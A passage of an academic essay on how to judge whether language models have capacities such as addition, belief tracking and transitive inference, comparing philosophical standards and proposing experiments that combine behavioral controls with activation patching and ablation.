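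Four mechanisms are useful for comparing the standards. Three are ways to add numbers: a lookup table of stored answers, a collection of small rules, and rotation. The fourth is the lookback, which matches labels to retrieve what a character in a story believes.

### Resemblance to the human mechanism

On the strictest standard, a model has a capacity only if its mechanism resembles the one in people. One argument for this standard is that psychological terms like "belief" and "memory" may name whatever it is in people that explains certain behavior, much as "gold" named a particular metal long before anyone knew about atoms. Pyrite looks like gold but isn't gold, because it is a different substance. By the same reasoning, a process that passes false-belief tests is not theory of mind if it works differently from the process in people.

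Whether a model's mechanism resembles the human one also matters in practice. When a child passes a false-belief test, adults expect the child to be able to do related things, such as keep a surprise secret. These expectations come from experience with people. A model that passes the test with a similar mechanism would probably meet many of them, but one with an unfamiliar mechanism might meet none.

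The human mechanism is hard to specify. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15, add long numbers column by column on paper, and estimate when shopping. Someone trained on an abacus may picture the beads. All of these people can add. Anyone who accepts all their methods needs a reason to reject rotation other than that people don't seem to use it. Psychologists have no agreed step-by-step account of how people track beliefs, so nobody can check whether lookbacks resemble what people do.

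Millière and Rathkopf call the attitude behind this standard "mechanistic chauvinism". They define it as the tendency to treat any substantive difference between a model's strategy and human strategies as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does at least as well as the average person. This charge does not quite answer the argument about gold, because someone who makes that argument can accept that rotation is fully general and still deny that it is the same kind of thing as human addition. The variety of human methods is a better reply, because it suggests that addition was never a single mechanism.

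### Generality without resemblance

Millière and Rathkopf propose judging competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are. A model with a giant lookup table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot use the stored sums to solve a new problem. A model that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if no person adds that way.

They consider the objection that human cognition is the only suitable yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of cognition that uses language and models learn from text people produced. They agree that research has to start with comparisons to people, but they treat human capacities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls investigative kinds, which guide a search without setting conditions that everything found must meet. Someone looking for eyes in unfamiliar animals might start with the human eye and its single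 lens, but an insect's compound eye would still count because the insect can see with it, even though it has many lenses.

They also argue that whether a model has a capacity should be an empirical question. If the definition of adding includes facts about brain tissue, a computer cannot add, and no experiment could show otherwise. They therefore set physical implementation aside and compare algorithms. This argument works against a definition that mentions brain tissue, but a defender of the human standard can instead require an algorithm like the human one. That requirement is empirical, since a model could pass or fail it. The objection to it is again that people use more than one procedure.

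### Unification in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz hold that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they assess a mechanism by how much it connects. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models.

Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, connects different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and may keep them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its internal representation of the board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one procedure that produces them.

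Their main example of principled understanding is the small network that went from memorizing sums modulo 113 to computing them by rotation. They add that this kind of transition typically makes a network simpler, as measured, for example, by the length of its shortest description. They call the result crystallized understanding, because the network can apply the principle but cannot discover a new one for a new type of problem. On this view, a capacity to add doesn't require a capacity to learn other kinds of arithmetic.

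A procedure can be general without reaching the top tier, principled understanding. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence whatever its words are, but Beckmann and Queloz do not place them in that tier because the heads do not connect facts. Beckmann and Queloz do not discuss lookbacks, which also work with any name or drink. Lookbacks seem to fit the middle tier best, since they connect a character, a container and its contents within a particular story.

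The tiers classify mechanisms, and a model usually applies several to the same problem. Beckmann and Queloz compare its answer to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They cite a study by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model's weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model then recited much less text word for word but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Research on syllogisms has found a circuit that follows the form of an argument, but circuits that respond to its content can outweigh it. Models accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruits more readily than an equally valid one about apples and institutions. Such a model has a mechanism for logical reasoning that doesn't reliably determine its answers.

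Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people can also notice a shortcut, override it, and look for fewer and more general principles. They think this earns people a kind of trust that models have not earned. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model, but it is little evidence about whether the model can add. People don't look for such principles when they add up a bill, and a model that writes out a sum and corrects it may have some of the same control.

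Rotation also resembles a committee more than its place at the top suggests, because the network combines the scores from five circles. Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a glimpse of mechanisms working in parallel. Unlike a collection of unrelated rules, the circles still form one procedure, because the same equation describes all five and only the frequency differs.

### What the state does

Other philosophers start from a particular mental state, such as belief, and ask what an internal state would have to do to count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for a representation of what a model itself believes:

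- Accuracy: the representation marks statements correctly as true or false on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a model that strongly believes Paris is in France also disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement does not change the belief.
- Uniformity: researchers can read the representation in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
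- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

They argue that none of these is enough by itself. In their earlier work, probes that seemed to detect whether a model took common facts to be true were more than 80 percent accurate, but only 40 to 60 percent accurate when the statements included negations. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of what most people in the West believe could be as consistent as one of what is true.

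Use is the hardest condition to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and then asking what to take in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the belief. But a belief's effect generally depends on what the model is trying to do, since accurate beliefs are as useful for lying as for being honest.

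The conditions can be met to varying degrees. Uniformity is included partly for convenience, because researchers could do little with a representation that took a different form for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth separately for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that plays the role of belief.

Lookbacks concern what Bob believes, not what the model believes, but similar conditions can apply to them. The model's answers are mostly accurate on simple stories, and the swaps show that it uses the labels. Uniformity is less certain because the directions for the labels differed considerably between the two datasets. The CausalToM questions did not test coherence, which they could have done by asking whether Bob believes that the bottle does not contain beer.

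In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from several theories of mental representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state counts as a representation only if it carries information about the world, causes behavior, takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, or results from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five, at least to some degree, but concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them slightly.

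The theories differ on whether memorized answers qualify. They do if a representation only has to carry information, but may not if it has to take part in reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules. They suggest that this may make its behavior "less psychological", because there would be no small set of rules for manipulating representations in pursuit of a goal. They also describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behavior, whatever is inside it. On this view, a mechanism matters only as evidence of how the system will behave.

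*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends a standard for knowledge that depends directly on interventions. The standard comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described tacit knowledge of a rule as more than behaving in accordance with it but less than storing it explicitly. Its main requirement is causal systematicity, which means that answers sharing a pattern of meaning must also share a cause. Suppose a model completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". If both answers depend on a common causal factor, changing that factor changes both, whereas if the model has memorized the two sentences separately, changing one stored answer doesn't affect the other.

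Meng and colleagues provided evidence of such a factor in 2022, when they edited facts in GPT-J. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, should also change the model's answers to paraphrases of the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and leave unrelated facts alone. Their edits mostly had these effects. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to change answers to paraphrases or affected other facts, and later work found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in a stronger sense.

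### Four mechanisms compared

The table applies these standards to the four mechanisms. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because the philosophers discuss only some of the mechanisms.

| Standard | Lookup table | Many small rules | Rotation | Lookbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resembles the human mechanism | in part, since people memorize small sums | in part, since people estimate | apparently not | unknown |
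| is general and flexible (Millière and Rathkopf) | no | yes, if the rules also work together on new problems | yes | yes, within simple stories |
| unifies cases (Beckmann and Queloz) | no | partly | yes, by one principle | yes, by connecting facts in a story |
| takes the same form across cases (Herrmann and Levinstein) | no | partly | yes | uncertain across kinds of story |
| works through a common causal factor (Budding) | no | for each rule, but perhaps not for addition | yes | yes, for retrieving contents |
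| carries information that affects the answer (two of the conditions in Goldstein and Levinstein) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The verdicts differ most when the mechanism is a set of small rules that together cover nearly every case. Suppose a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 300 using only two kinds of rules. Ten rules each detect one possible last digit of the result, and 61 each detect a range of ten values, from 0–9 up to 600–609. For any sum, one rule of each kind applies, and the two together determine the answer. The model needs 71 rules, whereas a lookup table for the same problems needs 90,601 entries.

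This model can solve sums it never saw in training, which is the property Millière and Rathkopf value in a general algorithm. It also unifies a great deal, since each rule covers many problems, but it has no single principle of the kind Beckmann and Queloz rank highest. By Budding's standard, it could have tacit knowledge of all 71 rules but not of addition, if no component contributes to every sum. These verdicts are compatible because they are answers to different questions about the model.

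However, the example leaves out how a rule detects that a sum lies between 90 and 99. All 61 range rules might use a single internal estimate of the sum, which would then be a common causal factor, or each rule might recognize the problems it covers in its own way. Researchers could test this by finding a place where the model seems to hold the estimate and raising it by 10. If the rules share the estimate, answers throughout the range should rise by 10, whereas no single change of this kind should work if each rule has its own detector. Part of the seemingly philosophical disagreement about small rules is therefore empirical.

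### How general is general enough

People also make mistakes in arithmetic, and hardly anyone can add two twenty-digit numbers in their head. Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system can do under ideal conditions, so a person who forgets a carry when tired can still be competent at addition. The same standard should apply to models, but the ideal conditions should not include unlimited training, because then even a lookup table would be complete.

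One way to set the limit is to ask whether a system needs only more time and space to handle larger inputs, or more content as well. A person who knows the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and how to carry can add numbers of any length with enough paper, without learning anything more. The other methods need more content as the numbers grow.

| Method | What it needs for numbers from 0 to 300 | What it needs for numbers from 0 to 999 |
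|---|---|---|
| lookup table | 90,601 entries | 1,000,000 entries |
| rules for last digits and ranges of ten | 71 rules | 210 rules |
| column addition | 100 one-digit sums and carrying | the same |

Rotation in language models falls between the last two rows. Circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers determine only the last two digits of a sum. To get the remaining digits, a model needs an estimate of the sum's size or another circle that repeats every 1,000 numbers. The small network that adds modulo 113 doesn't have this problem because its numbers never exceed 112.

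By this measure, column addition is the most general of the methods, although it contains a lookup table of one-digit sums. A mechanism can therefore include memorized entries and still count as having the capacity, depending on how the rest of the mechanism uses them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the entry for 6 and 9 contributes to many larger sums.

The measure is a matter of degree and has no natural cutoff. Researchers can avoid choosing one by stating the range that a capacity claim covers. For example, the 71 rules support the claim that a model can add numbers up to 300, but not that it can add whole numbers of any size.

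Errors need careful interpretation because two systems with the same score can fail in different ways. A person who forgets to carry in one sum out of fifty scores 98 percent, with mistakes scattered across many kinds of problems. A model that lacks the rule for one range of results might also score 98 percent, but fail whenever the result falls in that range. The first pattern suggests a general mechanism that is sometimes unreliable, and the second suggests a gap in the mechanism.

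Consistency isn't enough either. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is in the top number, so for 226 − 68 they get 242. Their procedure is uniform and applies to numbers of any length, but they have not learned to subtract. A standard based on generality therefore also needs a condition like Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy, though it can't require perfection. People also got some of the passages about David and the wine wrong, and few psychologists would conclude from this that they have no theory of mind.

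### When two algorithms are the same

All of these standards depend on how much detail researchers use to describe a mechanism. At the coarsest level, a lookup table and rotation do the same thing, since both take two numbers and return their sum. At the finest level, two copies of a model trained from different random seeds have different algorithms, and so do any two people. Someone can therefore credit a model with a human capacity or deny it one by choosing a coarser or finer description.

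*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that a network has no single correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and a component at one level is often itself a mechanism with smaller parts. None of these levels is more real than the others. On this view, researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best level depends on what they want to explain.

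A capacity claim should mainly explain where a model will succeed and where it will fail, which suggests using the coarsest description of the mechanism that still predicts this. "Returns the sum" is too coarse because it omits that a lookup table fails on every missing entry. A description that names each attention head is too fine if other heads could do the same job without changing any answer. By this standard, the clock and the pizza, the two proposed methods of modular addition, are different algorithms in a network with one circle, because the pizza fails there on sums that the clock can solve. In a network with several circles, they are nearly the same for a claim about adding.

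Researchers' interests determine which claim they test, such as whether a model can add numbers up to 300, but not whether the claim is true. The pluralism of Williams and colleagues still allows some descriptions to be wrong. Small rules and rotation can both correctly describe the same neurons at different levels, but if they predict different answers after the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

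### Revising the concept of a capacity

Millière and Rathkopf expect concepts of capacities to change as researchers discover mechanisms. Researchers use a concept to search for a mechanism, use what they find to refine the concept where it was too crude, and then search again with the improved concept. Millière and Rathkopf think this could eventually lead to categories designed for artificial systems and quite unlike the human ones researchers started with. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the related possibility that existing concepts of the mind have no definite application to language models and that philosophers should design better ones.

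Psychologists have revised concepts in this way before. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he got better from day to day at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practicing. Findings like this led psychologists to separate memory for events from memory for skills. Besides describing Molaison's case, the distinction predicted that other people with similar brain damage would lose memory for events but keep memory for skills.

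Researchers who study language models risk adjusting a concept until their model fits it. If they define belief tracking as matching labels for characters and containers, any model with lookbacks counts as tracking beliefs, and no further experiment could count against the claim. Millière and Rathkopf find the same fault in definitions that mention brain tissue, though those definitions exclude every language model.

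Budding's criterion for tacit knowledge is looser than Davies's but still testable. Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because inputs with related meanings did not share an identical internal property that would send them through the same process. Budding requires only that such inputs lie close together in the network's internal space, provided that the network still processes them through a common causal factor. Interventions can show that a network does not meet this requirement. A network that had memorized each answer separately would fail both Davies's test and Budding's.

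Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition is riskier to revise. They expect better methods to reveal uniform representations that current probes miss, and they insist that this would not weaken the condition. That is reasonable as long as the methods only read what a model represents. But a powerful enough decoder could compute whether a statement is true, and researchers using it would then find the same "belief" format in almost any model, just as unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to almost any algorithm. Researchers who revise the criterion therefore also have to limit what the decoder can compute.

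A revised concept should also classify clear cases correctly. Psychologists can accept that belief tracking uses general-purpose retrieval, or that it comes in degrees, and continue to study the same ability. But if the definition left out false beliefs, a model would count as tracking Sally's belief even if it always answered "box", which is the mistake the Sally-Anne task was designed to detect.

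## Designing studies that join behavioral controls and interventions

After defining a capacity, researchers must decide how much of the evidence for it should come from a model's behavior and how much from its internals. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that behavior has to come first.

### Why internal evidence cannot replace behavior

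Researchers looking for beliefs in a model often find a candidate state among its activations and check whether it has features of belief, such as the four conditions Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. Friedman and Duede object that a different state could pass the same checks. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defense.

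Like a belief, an acceptance influences what someone says and does, and it has to fit reasonably well with other acceptances. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. A probe that separates true statements from false ones can't detect this difference, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

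Friedman and Duede take the general point from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that studying neural circuits is not enough to explain behavior. Someone who examined a single ostrich feather would not learn that birds fly. In a more detailed example, researchers studying weakly electric fish, which locate objects with an electric field, had been applying signals to the whole fish. When they observed fish catching prey, they realized that prey produce signals over a much smaller area. When they applied signals to a similarly small area, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

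Interventions depend on behavior too, because researchers find circuits by their effect on a model's answers, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. This search finds a circuit for whatever the chosen questions test. If a model can answer a set of belief questions by repeating the last location mentioned in the text, the search will find the components that repeat that location.

However, the argument about acceptance counts mainly against probes, and interventions can separate explanations that behavior leaves open. Suppose a model calls a bridge safe when the user wants to photograph it but not when the user wants to drive a truck across it. This could be acceptance, or the model might have the same estimate of the bridge's strength both times and require more certainty before it says "safe" to the driver. A researcher could copy the activation that encodes the estimate from the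 truck conversation into the photograph conversation. If the answer changes, the estimate itself probably depends on the stakes; if it doesn't, the stakes may affect a later step.

Researchers would have no reason to try this swap if they hadn't first seen the answers change with the stakes, so Friedman and Duede are right that behavioral work should come first. They also accept that mechanistic research is worth doing, but doubt that it contributes the most. That may be true for their main questions, such as when to trust a model, but it is less convincing for capacity claims, because different internal processes can give the same answers on every item anyone has tried.

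### Internal evidence as part of a test's validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, already uses evidence about how people reach their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists five sources of evidence that a test score means what researchers say it means: test content, response processes, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. Evidence from response processes shows that the mechanism producing the answers matches the one the interpretation of the score assumes.

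Psychologists often collect such evidence from people by timing their responses or asking them to think aloud. Thinking aloud is a poor guide to how language models work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it did addition. Interventions provide more direct evidence of the same kind.

Lin uses "mechanistic substitution" to describe a model producing an answer by a different process from the one the test assumes, and treats this as the fundamental problem with giving human tests to models. For example, Llama 2 70B outperformed both people and GPT-4 on a test of noticing faux pas because it tended to say that characters were ignorant, which happened to be right. When researchers added stories that implied a character did know, the model failed to adjust. But Lin often attributes models' answers to statistical pattern matching in general, which explains little about any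 particular answer. A model trained to predict text could match labels, compare numbers or repeat a phrase, so researchers have to establish for each test whether substitution has occurred.

Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter, causal definition in 2004, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Interventions bear on the causal condition, but swaps and ablations do so differently. A swap changes what a model represents on one occasion, such as which of two players is stronger, but not how well the model works this out. To vary the capacity itself, researchers have to damage the mechanism through ablation, or compare stages of training, and see whether the score changes with the capacity.

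Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers the causal view too demanding for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers an older view, introduced by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, which defines a capacity by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other capacities and to observable results. For example, scores on a reasoning test should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Researchers should specify such a network before they write the test.

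Comparing a test with related measures is useful, but it cannot exclude a shortcut that works on several tests. If some models exploit the order of the statements in one reasoning test, they may do so in others, and their scores would then correlate as expected. A failed correlation is also hard to interpret, because either the test or the theory could be wrong, as Freiesleben acknowledges. Knowing how a model produced its answers would help in both cases. The lack of a known mechanism for reasoning is also less of an obstacle if the claim concerns only one narrow kind.

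Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe where interventions fit in a sequence of work. They ask when a match between a model's behavior and people's justifies treating the model as an explanation of human cognition, and they divide the research into four stages:

1. Adapt the human task to the model, for example by turning a visual puzzle into a grid of digits.
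2. Specify how the model's outputs correspond to human measures, such as word probabilities to reading times.
3. Compare the model with people, especially on the items where theories disagree.
4. Compare different models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which components the match requires.

Ablations and other interventions belong mainly to the fourth stage, although internal evidence can also help with the second and third. Shah and colleagues therefore treat a behavioral match as the start of a causal investigation. Because a model can have an ability without making the errors people make, the third stage for a capacity claim needs behavioral controls instead of a comparison with people.

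### Transitive inference: removing routes with behavioral controls

Transitive inference is concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. In real sport that conclusion may be wrong, so the instructions have to state that a stronger player always beats a weaker one.

Suppose eleven players are ranked from A, the best, to K, the worst. A model reads ten statements, from "A beats B" to "J beats K", and then a question about two of the players. (The letters stand for invented names, since real letters have a familiar order.) The model could answer many such questions correctly without combining any statements.

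| Alternative route | Why it gives right answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| list position | stronger players appear in earlier lines | scramble the lines |
| finding the same pair | the question repeats a statement | ask only about players who are not neighbors |
| win counts | A never loses and K never wins | ask only about the third to ninth players |
| familiar names | the model already knows who is stronger | use invented names in a new order each time |
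| a habit of saying "yes" | most right answers happen to be "yes" | ask about each pair in both directions |

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about neighbors in an order, and two of these routes appeared together. The model answered those questions well by finding the same pair in its input. It also did better than chance on non-neighbors, but only if one of them was at an end of the order. Geerts and colleagues point out that a model can succeed on the end items just by learning that an item with only one neighbor is always at an end.

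Leaving out only A and K would not be enough. B and J each have one win and one loss, like the players between them, but B lost to the only unbeaten player, which a model that also counts opponents' wins could use. The third to ninth players all have one win and one loss, and so do all their opponents.

The closest existing study uses most of these controls. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open-weight models orderings of eleven items and analyzed questions about the middle seven. They also tested familiar items, such as countries ranked by population, and told the models to use only the comparisons in the prompt. When the models answered directly, their accuracy was still higher with true comparisons than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Instructions alone therefore do not stop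 models from using what they already know about familiar items.

### What the remaining routes predict

A model that passes these controls could still work in at least two ways. It might place the players on an internal scale and compare two players' positions, or it might go from one statement to the next until it connects the two.

Russin and colleagues showed that the two strategies should lead to opposite patterns of error. If a model compares places with some random noise, its accuracy for players d places apart is

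P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, accuracy is 63 percent for neighbors and 98 percent for players six places apart. A model that works step by step should instead do worse as the distance grows, because it needs more steps.

Accuracy generally rose with distance for familiar items when the prompt contained no comparisons, but for new orders it fell with distance in 15 of 18 models. Forty people showed the same contrast between an order they had learned and new ones. The models' behavior suggests that they work step by step on new orders, but a trend across many questions does not show how a model reached any particular answer.

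A patch can test this more directly. Take two lists that give the players in different orders:

- List 1: A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, K
- List 2: A, B, G, H, I, J, C, D, E, F, K

Three of the ten statements differ between the lists, and only in who loses. In list 2, B beats G instead of C, F beats K instead of G, and J beats C instead of K. This moves E from fifth place to ninth, although D still beats E and E still beats F.

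The model reads list 2 and then "Does E beat C?" or "Does E beat G?" Both answers should be "no". The researcher copies the residual stream at "E" in the question from a run on list 1 into this run, one layer at a time. At that token the model has read every statement but not the other player's name, so the copied activation cannot simply contain the answer.

| What the copied activation carries about E | Does E beat C? | Does E beat G? |
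|---|---|---|
| only E's name and neighbors | no | no |
| E's place in list 1 (fifth) | yes | no |
| the players E beats in list 1 | no | yes |

In list 2, C is seventh and G is third, so a player in fifth place would beat C but not G. In list 1, E beats G but not C. The researcher should write down these predictions before running the patch.

If a model works step by step after reading both names, both answers should stay "no". But they would also stay "no" if the researcher had patched the wrong layer. The researcher therefore needs a separate patch that should change an answer if the model works step by step.

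In list 2, the answers to "Does H beat J?" and "Does I beat D?" are both "yes". A model that answers the second question by working down the list from I passes J and C before it reaches D. If the researcher waits until the model reaches C, then copies only the player reached so far into the run on H and J, the model will continue down from C and never find J, so it should answer "no". A model that compares places should still answer "yes" whichever places are copied, because H and I both rank above J and D.

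### Control interventions

When a question has only two possible answers, a patched activation that merely disrupts the model will produce the predicted answer about half the time. A patch therefore supports a hypothesis only if it reverses clearly more than half of the answers, including on questions where the predicted change is from "no" to "yes".

As a content-matched control, the researcher should also copy E's activation from a third list in which E is again ninth and has the same neighbors, but the players above them are in a different order. This patch should change nothing if the activation carries E's place. If the researcher narrows the patch to a few learned directions, patching the same number of random directions should have much less effect.

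Scrambling the lines prevents a model from inferring a player's rank from its position in the list, but a copied activation can still carry that position, so list position needs a second check at this stage. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that three open-weight models use order of mention to locate the facts in a prompt. In the example, keeping both statements about E on the same lines in both lists prevents the patch from changing E's position. The researcher should then repeat the experiment with the lines of list 1 in a different order, which should not affect the result.

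*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to separate position from structure, using pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but change sentence structure differently. The two edits should be interchangeable if a network is sensitive only to word order, but each should work only on its own sentence if the network is sensitive to structure. For the players, one edit could move E's statements down the page and lower E's rank, while another moves them equally far and raises E's rank.

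Finally, the researcher should remove the supposed component while the model answers ordinary questions, as Steele and colleagues did with the belief router. If the model relies on this component, accuracy should fall more for players several places apart than for neighbors, because a single statement contains the answer for neighbors.

### New items and other models

If the patches suggest that a model compares places, researchers can use this to predict an error. They give the model two separate lists of eight players and ask whether the third player in one list beats the sixth player in the other. No statement connects the two lists, so the right answer is "cannot tell". A model that works step by step should give that answer, but one that compares places may answer that the third player wins.

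The researchers can then add one statement that the last player in the sixth player's list beats the first player in the other list. This makes the sixth player the stronger of the two, so both kinds of model should get the question right. If an error then disappears, it would be hard to explain by the length or difficulty of the prompt.

Researchers should then repeat the full set of tests in models of other sizes and families that pass the behavioral controls. Russin and colleagues tested the behavior of 22 language models but intervened on only one of them, Qwen3-32B. Researchers should also test each model with and without written reasoning. A model might compare places when it has to answer at once but go through the statements one by one when it can write. Outsiders cannot patch a closed frontier model, but they can give it the two separate lists. If the error reliably accompanied the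 comparison of places in open models, finding it in a closed model would be some evidence that the closed model also compares places.

### Which claim each result would support

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| accuracy falls to chance with scrambled lines or without the end players | the earlier score came from list position or win counts |
| accuracy stays high, E's activation changes the answers to "yes" and "no", and the model makes the predicted error on separate lists | the model works out an order and compares places in it |
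| accuracy stays high, copying the player reached so far reverses the answer, and the model answers "cannot tell" on separate lists | the model connects the players step by step |
| accuracy stays high, but no patch has a predicted effect | the model combines the statements by an unknown method |
| removing a component lowers accuracy, but patching it does not reverse answers | the model needs the component, but what it contributes is unknown |
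| the results differ between models or list lengths | a separate claim for each model or range of lengths |

A model can reach an answer that no single statement contains by comparing places or by working step by step, so either method could support a claim that the model can make transitive inferences. But if the model makes the predicted error on separate lists, the claim should cover only lists that connect all the players. A claim that the model follows a chain of deductions would require evidence that it works step by step.

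Russin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that encoded the familiar order of items, such as US states by population. Erasing it lowered accuracy on familiar comparisons but did not impair answers after written reasoning. Ablating 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relevant statements during reasoning, impaired answers after written reasoning but not familiar comparisons. Erasing random directions or ablating random heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the two kinds of question depend on different parts of the model.

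But when the researchers inverted the direction, which should have made small states look large, the model did not reliably give the opposite answers, as small networks trained on the task had. Writing an unrelated order into the direction also changed the direct answers only slightly. The experiments therefore support the claim that Qwen3-32B needs this direction to compare familiar items, but they do not establish that the model reads each item's place from it.
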